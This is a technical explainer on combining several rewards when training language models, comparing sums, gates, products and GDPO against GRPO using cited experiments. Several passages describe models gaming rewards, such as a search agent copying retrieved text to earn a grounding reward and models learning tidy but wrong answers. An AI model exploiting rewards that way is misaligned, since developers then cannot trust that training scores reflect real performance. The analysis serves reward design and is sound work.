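Smaller style weights would also fix this ranking. With weights of 0.3 each, the wrong but tidy answer scores 0.9, just below the plain correct one. But the sum can still favour the worse policy. A policy that is always tidy and never correct averages 0.9, while one that is correct 80% of the time and never tidy averages 0.8. With the gate, their averages are 0 and 0.8.

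Liu and colleagues compared gating with reweighting on competition maths problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

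They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, with both rewards weighted equally. The AIME results were:

| Training | Length reward | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy on AIME with both training methods. But across all five maths benchmarks, GDPO gained on three and lost a little on one, while GRPO gained only on AIME and lost on three. The benefit of a gate may therefore depend on how the training method normalizes the rewards. GDPO's 4.6-point gain on AIME is also small in absolute terms, at 22 more correct answers out of 480 (16 per problem).

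Gating also made the weights more useful. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25, overruns rose steadily on both AIME and the easier MATH benchmark.

This gate will predictably lead to more overruns. A wrong answer gets no reward for being short, so training no longer discourages long attempts at problems the model cannot solve. If those attempts waste computing time, brevity has some value even in a wrong answer, and the developer should leave part of the length reward ungated.

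### A search agent and its penalties

Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* gives a practitioner's account of replacing a sum of rewards with a gate. It describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward, F1, measured word overlap between the answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A grounding reward measured how much of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. Training also penalized tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

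Verma first added all five rewards with fixed weights. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while exact matches on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the model searched roughly once per question. A model can earn the grounding reward by searching once and copying from whatever it finds, whether or not the answer is right. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit.

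The new reward was

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and grounding and each penalty have their own weights. The gate, F1 × σ(F1), is 0 for an F1 of 0, 0.31 for 0.5 and 0.73 for 1.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That makes no difference to GRPO, which uses only the reward's value for each finished output and never differentiates it. The smooth gate is useful because a half-right answer gets part of the extra reward. Multiplying by F1 alone would do almost the same, since σ(F1) only ranges from 0.5 to 0.73.

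Putting the penalties behind the gate is risky. An answer with an F1 of 0 scores 0 whether the model made one search or fifty. If the penalties exceed the grounding reward by 2 points, a perfect answer scores 1 − 0.73 × 2 = −0.46, which is lower than the 0 a completely wrong answer gets. Elsewhere in the book, Verma recommends always applying penalties for invalid and repeated actions, which avoids both problems.

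In a later comparison, the gated reward did better than the sum. The sum didn't collapse this time, so adding the rewards was probably not the only cause of the earlier failures. Verma also reports average scores of 30.8% and 23.1% from two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset. The unexplained 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall under the original sum. Verma's account is stronger evidence of how a sum can fail than of how much a gate helps.

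### When the gate leaves too little feedback

People often object that gates make feedback sparse. If 2% of a model's outputs are correct, a group of eight contains no correct output about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). With a hard gate, every output in such a group scores 0, so the group has no reward differences for GRPO to use.

Without the gate, the style rewards would still differ between outputs, but the model would learn to write tidy wrong answers. Correct answers are equally rare with or without the gate. The developer needs feedback that leads toward correctness, which style rewards do not provide.

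Verma suggests sorting the rewards for agents by when they should count. Rewards for valid format and safe behaviour always count, as do penalties for looping. Rewards for progress count only when a program confirms the progress, for instance by checking that a web form contains the right values. A reward for clicking on the form would teach the model to keep clicking. Rewards for extras such as efficiency count only after confirmed progress or success. Training on worked examples first, or starting with easier tasks, also helps because the model then meets these conditions more often.

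Rewards for intermediate steps have their own risks. Liu and colleagues trained a coding model on the share of tests passed and a length reward gated on passing all of them, then added an ungated reward for running without errors. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on each of the four benchmarks, including from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four. A program that runs is closer to being correct than one that crashes, but rewarding programs for running does not reliably produce correct ones.

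A gate also magnifies scoring mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct answer that has all the style qualities, the answer loses 1.0 under the original sum and 2.2 under the gate. Developers should therefore test the checker on known correct answers before they gate anything on it. They can ignore the correlation that the gate creates between correctness and style, since it follows from the rule they chose.

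### Adding log-probabilities when every quality matters

Qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness come in degrees, so a hard gate can be too crude. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead proposed transforming each reward before adding it. Their method is for reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In such a model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between the answers' scores.

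An answer counts as good on a quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The combined score adds the logarithms of the probabilities that it is good:

u = log σ(r1 − reference1) + log σ(r2 − reference2)

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements on the two qualities are independent, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both, so the sum works as a logical "and".

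For example, suppose one answer scores 3 above the reference on helpfulness and 3 below it on harmlessness, while another matches the reference on both. The raw differences add up to 0 for both answers. After the transformation, the lopsided answer scores about −3.10 and the even one −1.39. The lopsided answer has a 95% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 5% chance on harmlessness, which gives it a 4.5% chance of being good on both. The even answer has a 50% chance on each, or 25% for both.

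The logarithm comes from the training objective. Suppose training maximizes the average of u minus γ times a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(u/γ), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If γ is 1, the multiplier is the probability that the answer is good on both qualities. The trained model should behave as though someone had sampled answers from the original model and kept only those judged good on both.

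The transformation also gives less weight to further gains on an already high score. With a raw reward and γ = 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its probability under the ideal policy by about 10. After the transformation, the multiplier is about 1.01. Reward models probably cannot distinguish such answers reliably, so large updates based on the difference would mostly amplify errors.

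Wang and colleagues tested the rule by training a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every level of drift they compared. It also did better when they picked the best of up to 191 answers without further training. The advantage appeared even when the policy had barely drifted, and Wang and colleagues attribute this part mainly to the transformed sum favoring answers that are good on both qualities. Their measure of success also requires both, so the result would not apply to a goal in which a large gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss of harmlessness.

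This rule uses references instead of weights, and a higher reference for one quality makes training concentrate on that quality. The reference has to fit the prompt because a score of zero has no fixed meaning. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves such a reward model's predictions unchanged. When Wang and colleagues applied the transformation to helpfulness without subtracting a reference, the results got worse.

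The independence assumption concerns judgements of the same answer, so helpfulness and harmlessness can be correlated across the model's outputs without violating it. Duplicate reward models violate it. If two of them each give an answer an 80% chance of being good, and their judgements always agree, the chance that it is good on both is 80%. The formula gives 64%, so it still counts the same quality twice.

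Maximizing the average of u also differs from maximizing the joint success rate. Suppose nine in ten of one policy's answers have a 90% chance of being good on both qualities, and the rest have a 0.1% chance. Its joint success rate is about 81%. A second policy's answers all have a 50% chance. The averages of u are −0.79 and −0.69, respectively, so the second policy ranks higher despite its lower success rate. A developer may want this if an occasional terrible answer is very harmful. Otherwise, the probability itself is a better score than its logarithm.

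### Products and minimums

With yes/no qualities, multiplying the rewards gives the same result as taking the lowest one: 1 if the output has every quality and 0 otherwise. The average of either is the joint success rate. The choice between them matters for graded scores, such as these on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Scores | Sum | Product | Log of product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.5 |
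| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.5 |

The sum gives the even output and the lopsided one the same score, while the other rules rank the even output higher. The minimum gives the even output the same score as the output with 0.9 and 0.5, because it counts only the weaker quality.

Multiplying the scores suits a set of instructions with two steps that can fail independently. If each score is the chance that a step works, the product is the chance that the whole procedure works. Taking the minimum suits a safety leaflet in two languages, where each reader sees only one version and the developer wants to protect whichever group gets the less clear one.

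Multiplying scores requires a scale on which zero means worthless. On a scale from −1 to 1, two scores of −1 multiply to +1, the same as two perfect scores. Products also shrink as the number of qualities grows, so an output that scores 0.9 on ten qualities gets only 0.35. Taking the minimum requires comparable scores. If one scorer rarely goes above 0.4 and another rarely goes below 0.6, the minimum almost always comes from the first, so the second has almost no effect on training.

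### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues tested changing weights by training Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Because some qualities improve sooner than others, one of their methods adjusts the weights at every step:

1. For each reward, calculate its gradient.
2. Take the inner product of that gradient with the sum of all the gradients. The result is large if the reward still has a steep gradient and if raising it also raises the others.
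3. Multiply the reward's weight by the exponential of this number times a small constant, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

The weights started equal, but the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing. With GRPO, the checkpoints on the Pareto front averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.980. In the same experiment, fixed weights favouring accuracy gave the same accuracy, but with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.948.

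Most of the apparent advantage of changing weights could come from the choice of fixed weights and training settings. In another of their experiments, with a different learning-rate schedule and the usual limit on update size, fixed weights favouring conciseness and clarity gave 83.7%, 650 tokens and 0.970.

The method also doesn't account for the developer's priorities. Suppose the gradients for safety, helpfulness and detail all have length 1. Safety conflicts with the other two, with an inner product of −0.5 with each, while helpfulness and detail have an inner product of +0.5 with each other. Safety's total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the totals for helpfulness and detail are both 1. Safety therefore loses weight at every step, even though the developer didn't decide to make it less important.

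Lu and colleagues' other method starts from weights that the developer chooses. It multiplies every total by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV), where ΔHV measures how far the latest checkpoint extended the Pareto front. The multiplier is 0.5 if the checkpoint didn't extend the front and approaches 2 for large extensions. The ratios between the weights stay the same.

This multiplier should have almost no effect with standard GRPO, unless the reward also includes a penalty for drift that the multiplier does not affect. GRPO divides each total's distance from the group mean by the standard deviation, and doubling every total doubles both, so the advantages stay the same. In the GRPO results, accuracy was 85.0% with the method and 83.2% without it when the weights favoured accuracy, but 82.5% with it and 83.2% without it when the weights were equal. Differences this small may be variation between training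 runs. In methods that do not divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier changes the size of the updates.

Neither method removes a real trade-off. When Lu and colleagues trained Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, making replies shorter consistently reduced accuracy, and changing the weights helped little. A developer who can state a minimum level for each average may do better with constrained training, which uses learned multipliers to adjust the weights and move the averages toward those levels.

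### Removing conflicts from the examples

Some developers train on pairs of answers instead of scoring new outputs. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, raises the probability of the chosen answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Qualities can then conflict within the data, for example when the chosen answer is more helpful but less safe.

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *REWARD CONSISTENCY*, call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen answer scores higher on every reward. This means that it dominates the rejected answer. Their method, Reward Consistency Sampling, builds new pairs:

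1. Sample eight new answers to each prompt and add the two original ones.
2. Score all ten on every reward.
3. Keep the pairs in which one answer scores higher on everything.
4. From these, choose the pair with the largest gap on the quality currently being trained. When training several qualities at once, use the gap in their weighted sum.

The experiment testing this idea started with a model already trained to be harmless and trained it for helpfulness with DPO on UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to harmful requests. For the helpful win rate, GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before either kind of training.

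| Pairs used for helpfulness | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent original pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent original pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Filtering the original data preserved harmlessness but lost about four-fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest the filtered dataset may have been too small. But the inconsistent pairs were also only part of the data, and they produced the highest helpfulness of all. Training on a random subset of the same size as the consistent pairs would show how much of the loss came from having fewer examples.

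Filtering also discards information about acceptable trade-offs. Suppose someone asks which household chemicals they should never mix. One answer names the dangerous combinations, and the other refuses to help. If the first scores higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness, filtering removes the pair, even though it shows which trade-off the developer wants. Filtering keeps only pairs in which one answer wins on every reward, so it removes more pairs as rewards are added. If the rewards are unrelated and there are no ties, it keeps half of all pairs with two rewards and one in eight with four.

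Some of the discarded pairs may look inconsistent only because the reward models are wrong. The later version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through REWARD CONSISTENCY* (2026), classified 60% of the pairs in another dataset, HelpSteer2, as inconsistent on helpfulness or harmlessness. The earlier version found that 40% were inconsistent on harmlessness. If both counts used the same reward models, at least 20% of the pairs were inconsistent on helpfulness alone, even though the dataset marks the chosen answers as better.

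Sampling new answers recovered most of the lost helpfulness, but consistent pairs did not guarantee that both qualities would improve. Xu and colleagues' proof covers the gradients from a single pair, and training on many pairs can still make the model worse on some prompts. Even with the new pairs, harmlessness fell from 90.4% to 84.4%. With MODPO, a variant of DPO for several objectives, the new pairs gave a harmless rate of 65.0%, below the 69.4% from mixing the original helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Where strict consistency removes too many pairs, Xu and colleagues suggest requiring it only for the qualities most likely to conflict, or adding back 5% to 10% of the inconsistent pairs.

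### Giving an image model the full list of scores

*MIRO* (2025), a method for training text-to-image models, keeps the rewards separate instead of combining them into one score. Several reward models score each training image, for example on how attractive it is and how well it matches the caption. The image model learns to produce the image from its caption and these scores. A user can then request high scores on every quality, or a different balance, without retraining the model.

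Low-scoring images stay in the training data as examples of what low scores look like. Because the model sees all the scores for an image together, it can learn that a beautiful image with a missing object differs from a plain one that includes everything. The work reports better images and faster training.

The user still has to decide which combination of scores to request. A combination that is rare in the training data may be hard to produce. If nearly all the attractive images of crowded scenes leave something out, a model asked for high scores on both attractiveness and completeness has to go beyond its examples.

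### Matching the rule to the goal

| Situation | Rule | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each quality has value by itself | Weighted sum | Does not favour outputs that combine qualities |
| A quality is worthless without another | Gate | Little feedback while the main quality is rare |
| Every yes/no quality is essential | Product or minimum | No credit for partial success |
| Every quality matters to some degree | Log-sigmoid sum | Depends on the reference and punishes rare failures heavily |
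| The weakest quality determines the value | Minimum | Needs comparable scores |
| Each average must reach a set level | Constrained training | Needs reliable thresholds |
| Some qualities improve much faster | Changing weights | The final balance may not match the developer's priorities |
| Preference pairs conflict | Reward Consistency Sampling | Loses examples of acceptable trade-offs |
| Image users want different balances | Conditioning on all the scores | Rare combinations may be hard to produce |

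A weighted sum remains the best choice when each quality helps the user independently, as when a reply can settle a billing question, a delivery question or both. This holds even if the rewards are negatively correlated. Multiplying the rewards would give a score of zero to a reply that settles only one question, even though that reply still saves the customer a phone call.

A sum is also sensible when the interaction is small, or when nearly all the model's outputs already have every required quality. If 98% of the outputs from a model trained on a sum are correct, safe and in the right format, a new rule can raise the joint success rate by at most two percentage points. The developer would probably gain more by examining the remaining failures.

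## Normalizing several rewards during training

After choosing the rewards and their weights, a developer has to turn the scores into advantages. GRPO adds the weighted rewards and then normalizes the total, whereas GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them. Dividing a reward by its own spread, as GDPO does, changes how much one point of that reward contributes to the advantage.

### What GRPO discards

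Suppose a group contains two outputs, each scored by two yes/no rewards with equal weights. If one output earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better output earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The standard deviation doubles to 1.41, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71.

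Liu and colleagues say that GRPO collapses different reward combinations into identical advantages. Ignoring order, two outputs can have six pairs of totals. GRPO assigns advantages of ±0.71 for (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), and zero for (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). They argue that (0, 2) should cause a larger update than (0, 1) because its better output has both qualities rather than one.

GRPO loses information in two steps. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the outputs' scores, even with a single reward, so scores of 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. Adding the rewards hides how much each one contributed, so a correct but long answer and a wrong but short one can get the same total.

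Losing track of the individual rewards is a weakness only if their total is the wrong measure. In *BalCapRL*, a study of image captioning, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) state that in groups of three or more, with the other outputs fixed, GRPO's advantage for an output depends only on its total reward. They present this as a weakness, but a developer who chose a weighted sum has already decided that two outputs with the same total are equally good, and a method that treats them alike follows that decision.

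Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. The totals (0, 1) then give advantages of ±0.5 and (0, 2) gives ±1, so the advantages depend on the size of the gap but still not on which rewards produced it.

### The GDPO update

GDPO processes a batch of prompts as follows:

1. Sample a group of outputs for each prompt and score every output on every reward.
2. For each prompt and each reward, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation. A reward that is constant within the group contributes zero.
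3. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight and add the results.
4. Take these sums for all outputs to all prompts in the batch, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Use the results as advantages in the same kind of policy update as GRPO.

With two rewards, the sum in step 3 is

w1 × (r1 − mean of r1) / (standard deviation of r1) + w2 × (r2 − mean of r2) / (standard deviation of r2)

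In the group with totals (0, 1), only one reward varies, so the sums are ±0.71. In the group with totals (0, 2), both rewards contribute ±0.71, so the sums are ±1.41. If these two groups make up the whole batch, the standard deviation in step 4 is 1.29, and the final advantages are ±0.55 for the first group and still twice as large, ±1.10, for the second.

Step 4 stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. The mean it subtracts is already zero, so the step only rescales the whole batch by one number. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, some runs failed to converge.

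### Where the new distinctions come from

With four outputs, GDPO can also distinguish between outputs that have the same total reward. In this example, the two rewards have equal weights, and the last column gives GDPO's sums before the batch step.

| Output | r1 | r2 | GRPO | r1 normalized | r2 normalized | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.87 | −1.50 | −0.63 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +1.50 | +0.87 | +0.50 | +1.37 |
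| C | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.87 | +0.50 | −0.37 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.87 | +0.50 | −0.37 |

A, C and D each earn one reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO ranks A below C and D because it divides each reward by that reward's standard deviation in the group. The standard deviation is 0.58 for r1 and 0.50 for r2, so one point is worth 1/0.58 = 1.73 on r1, which A earned, and 1/0.50 = 2 on r2, which C and D earned.

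This distinction does not depend on how the qualities interact. Suppose r1 means that a reply is correct and r2 that it is in the customer's language. A, C and D are then equally useless, yet GDPO penalizes A more. If either quality were enough, all four replies would be equally good, but GDPO would still produce the same numbers. Because it normalizes each reward separately, it cannot account for one quality being worthless without another.

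GDPO can reverse a ranking that the developer's weights imply. If r1 has a weight of 1 and r2 a weight of 0.9, A's total is 1 and C's is 0.9. GDPO scores A at 0.87 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.48 and C at −0.87 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.42, so C ranks higher. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation that differs between prompts, but it divides the whole total. This changes how much the prompt counts in training but not the relative weights the developer set.

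Olaleye and colleagues derive the general rule. If we treat the standard deviations as fixed, GDPO's update follows a weighted sum of the raw rewards in which reward k has the weight

w_k / (standard deviation of reward k on that prompt)

The weights therefore differ from prompt to prompt and change as the model learns. This matters little for yes/no rewards in groups of four, because any reward that varies has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58. The range is wider in larger groups. If 8 of 16 outputs earn one reward and 15 of 16 earn another, the standard deviations are 0.52 and 0.25, so a point of the second reward counts about twice as much as a point of the first. The standard deviation is also 0.25 when only one output in 16 earns a reward, so GDPO gives extra weight to both rare successes and rare failures.

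Graded rewards can cause much larger shifts. Suppose four tool calls have accuracy scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and length scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, with weights of 1 and 0.3. In the weighted sum, the length difference between the last two contributes 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, about 1% of the 0.5 accuracy gap. After GDPO's normalization, the length difference contributes 0.6 and the accuracy gap 1.73, so a trivial difference in length counts about a third as much as the difference in accuracy. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that part of GDPO's updates may come from such noise. GRPO has a similar problem only when nothing else in the group varies, because its normalization then magnifies the small difference in the total.

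### Groups in which every total is equal

Liu and colleagues also discuss three outputs with totals of (1, 1, 1), for which GRPO gives no training signal. They suggest that these totals could come from rewards such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and state that GDPO "would yield non-zero advantages". With equal weights, it does not:

| Output | r1 | r2 | r1 normalized | r2 normalized | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
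| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1.15 | +1.15 | 0 |

Each reward taken alone has non-zero advantages, which may be what the passage means, but the update uses their sum.

Any two equally weighted rewards still cancel after normalization if every output has the same total. An output that gains on r1 loses the same amount on r2, so the two rewards have the same spread and exactly opposite deviations. Their sum of zero is also correct if the qualities are equally valuable by themselves, because no output is then better than another.

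With unequal weights, the totals differ, and both methods give a signal. With three or more rewards, GDPO can separate outputs even when their totals are equal. Suppose that, in a group of four outputs, A and B earn only r1, C earns only r2 and D earns only r3. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all four outputs an advantage of zero. GDPO gives A and B −0.13 and C and D +0.13, because r2 and r3 are rarer in this group and so have a smaller spread. This is an improvement only if the developer wants to favour rare qualities.

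Liu and colleagues count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces the most, and its margin grows with the number of outputs or rewards. The count measures variety rather than accuracy. Adding random numbers to GRPO's advantages would also raise the count, so the case for GDPO depends on how well the trained models perform.

### Tool calling, mathematics and code

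For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four outputs per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward, which compared the tool names and arguments with a reference, ranged from −3 to 3. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five training runs.

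| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | Before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, with larger gains for the smaller model. The version without division learned correctness about as well as GDPO during training but never learned the format. The different scales of the rewards may explain this failure. When the outputs to a prompt differ only in format, GRPO's division makes the one-point gap comparable in size to gaps on other prompts. Without division, the gap stays at one point, while gaps in correctness on other prompts can reach six.

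The maths experiments combined rewards for correctness and for meeting the 4,000-token limit, without a gate. Training ran for 500 steps with 16 outputs per problem. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy, with the GRPO result first and the GDPO result second.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6, 86.2 | 94.1, 93.9 | 93.9, 93.9 |
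| AIME | 23.1, 29.4 | 50.2, 53.1 | 54.6, 56.9 |
| AMC | 64.5, 69.0 | 83.8, 84.0 | 85.2, 84.3 |
| Minerva | 43.5, 44.0 | 53.2, 53.8 | 52.4, 51.9 |
| Olympiad | 44.3, 46.6 | 60.2, 59.7 | 66.8, 67.5 |

GDPO's models were more accurate than GRPO's in ten of the fifteen comparisons and less accurate in four, with one tie. The abstract's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is better supported by the results on the length limit, which GDPO's models exceeded less often in all fifteen. On AIME, both methods left the models less accurate than before training, so GDPO's advantage there was a smaller loss of accuracy. Training also reduced the share of AIME answers that exceeded the limit from between 71% and 92% to at most 11%.

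Both rewards were 0 or 1 here, so a difference in scale cannot explain the results. In training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, nearly all answers were within the limit after about 100 steps under both methods, but correctness had dropped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall and its longest answers grew, while GDPO's longest answers kept getting shorter. When one answer in 16 exceeds the limit and half are correct, GDPO weights the length reward about twice as heavily as the correctness reward. This would discourage the last few overlong answers, but it does not explain why GDPO also preserved more correctness.

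For code, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 problems. When the rewards were the share of tests passed and the gated length reward, the model trained with GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and exceeded the length limit about equally often.

With a third reward for running without errors, GDPO's advantage in passed tests disappeared. The methods were within 0.7 points of each other on every benchmark, and GRPO was slightly ahead on two. GDPO did better on the other two rewards, for error-free running and length. On CodeContests, for example, both methods passed 65.6% of tests, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors (2.5% compared with 3.9%) and fewer answers that were too long (15.8% compared with 19.3%).

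The maths and coding tables average 16 answers per question. This reduces sampling noise but does not measure how much the results would vary between training runs, so a half-point lead in these tables is weak evidence.

### Comparisons by other teams

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on code, using Qwen2.5-Coder models and their seven rewards. Both methods were baselines for one of their own, so they had no stake in which of the two did better. The scores are the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

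| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% |

The averages for GDPO and GRPO differ by less than 0.2 points at three of the four model sizes. GDPO leads by 1.6 points at 7B, where GRPO left the model slightly worse than before training. GDPO did better on the speed of correct programs with the two smaller models, and GRPO did better with the two larger ones.

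The point at which the weights are applied could affect this comparison. Hu and colleagues' formulas build the weights into the rewards, so passing all tests is worth 0.60 and valid syntax 0.05. GRPO preserves this difference. But if GDPO receives rewards that already include their weights, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weights, and all seven rewards count equally. Liu and colleagues avoid this by applying the weights after normalization. If the coding comparison did not do so, it tested GDPO with very different priorities from GRPO's.

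Olaleye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on tool calling with two, three and four rewards. The training score below is the weighted sum of the rewards, averaged over 500 steps, and its maximum rises with the number of rewards. Held-out accuracy is the final model's average accuracy reward on 500 new prompts.

| Rewards | Training score, GRPO | Training score, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, GRPO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO |
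|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 0.519 | 0.516 |

With either three or four rewards, GDPO had a higher training score than GRPO in every run. In held-out accuracy, the two methods were practically equal with four rewards, although only two runs per method had held-out scores. With three rewards, GDPO's average held-out accuracy was higher, but GRPO's seven runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.076. The gap of about 1.7 standard errors could easily be chance.

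A method can have a higher training score without producing a better final model. The score is an average over the whole run, so learning quickly raises a method's score even if the other method catches up later. The score also includes the secondary rewards, which were given only when accuracy was positive.

The two-reward result is the closest comparison to the tool-calling experiment of Liu and colleagues, which used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and found an advantage for GDPO. In their experiment, the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. Here, both rewards ranged from 0 to 1, with weights of 1 and 0.5, so normalizing them separately would change less. This may explain the difference in results, but the training data, batch size and tests also differed.

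### Captions and unsupervised reasoning

GDPO had much larger effects in two studies from 2026 that combined graded rewards. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images as input, to describe pictures in detail. They used three rewards:

- Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are visibly true and refer to something a person could point to in the image.
- Recall is the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption covers.
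- Linguistic quality is a language model's rating of clarity, fluency and coherence, set to zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference.

The comparison between separate normalization and ordinary GRPO used equal weights. DCScore measures a caption's correctness and completeness, CaptionQA tests whether the caption is enough to answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

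| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| GDPO | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

GRPO made the model worse on every benchmark. The gap on CapArena is far larger than the 7-point difference between two scores for what appears to be the same GDPO model, −12.0 here and −19.0 elsewhere in the study. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to GRPO's difficulty learning from several rewards that behave differently.

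The short captions suggest that the model may have gained precision by leaving things out, since a caption with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If precision varied more than recall within the groups, equal weights would have given precision more influence under GRPO. Training with GRPO and a larger weight on recall would show whether the model needed separate normalization or only better-chosen weights.

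The link between spread and influence is clearer in *Two is better than one*, in which Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems without using the correct answers. One reward was the share of the model's sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, plus a small bonus for the required format. The other, self-certainty, measured how strongly the model favoured particular next words over others. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, while the scale of self-certainty depends on vocabulary size, so there is no natural way to convert raw points of one into points of the other.

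Both versions gave the rewards equal weights. When the rewards were added before normalization, self-certainty contributed 10 to 20 times as much to the gradient as agreement did. With separate normalization, their contributions were similar. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at 73.0% with separate normalization and 69.4% without it. By step 280, it was 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gradient measurements support the explanation that self-certainty had dominated agreement when the rewards were added first.

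Normalization did not make the rewards reliable. Both versions also included KL-Cov, a penalty on changes to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the model's outputs less varied. Without this penalty, the model trained with separate normalization fell from 56.6% to 1.1% on GSM8K between steps 240 and 260. A model can be confident and consistent while giving wrong answers, and balancing the two rewards adds no information about which answers are right.

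### Checking what the normalization changes

With only the stored rewards from a sample of prompts, a developer can calculate before training how GDPO would change the weights. For each prompt, the developer divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation within the group, leaving out constant rewards, and compares the results with the intended weights.

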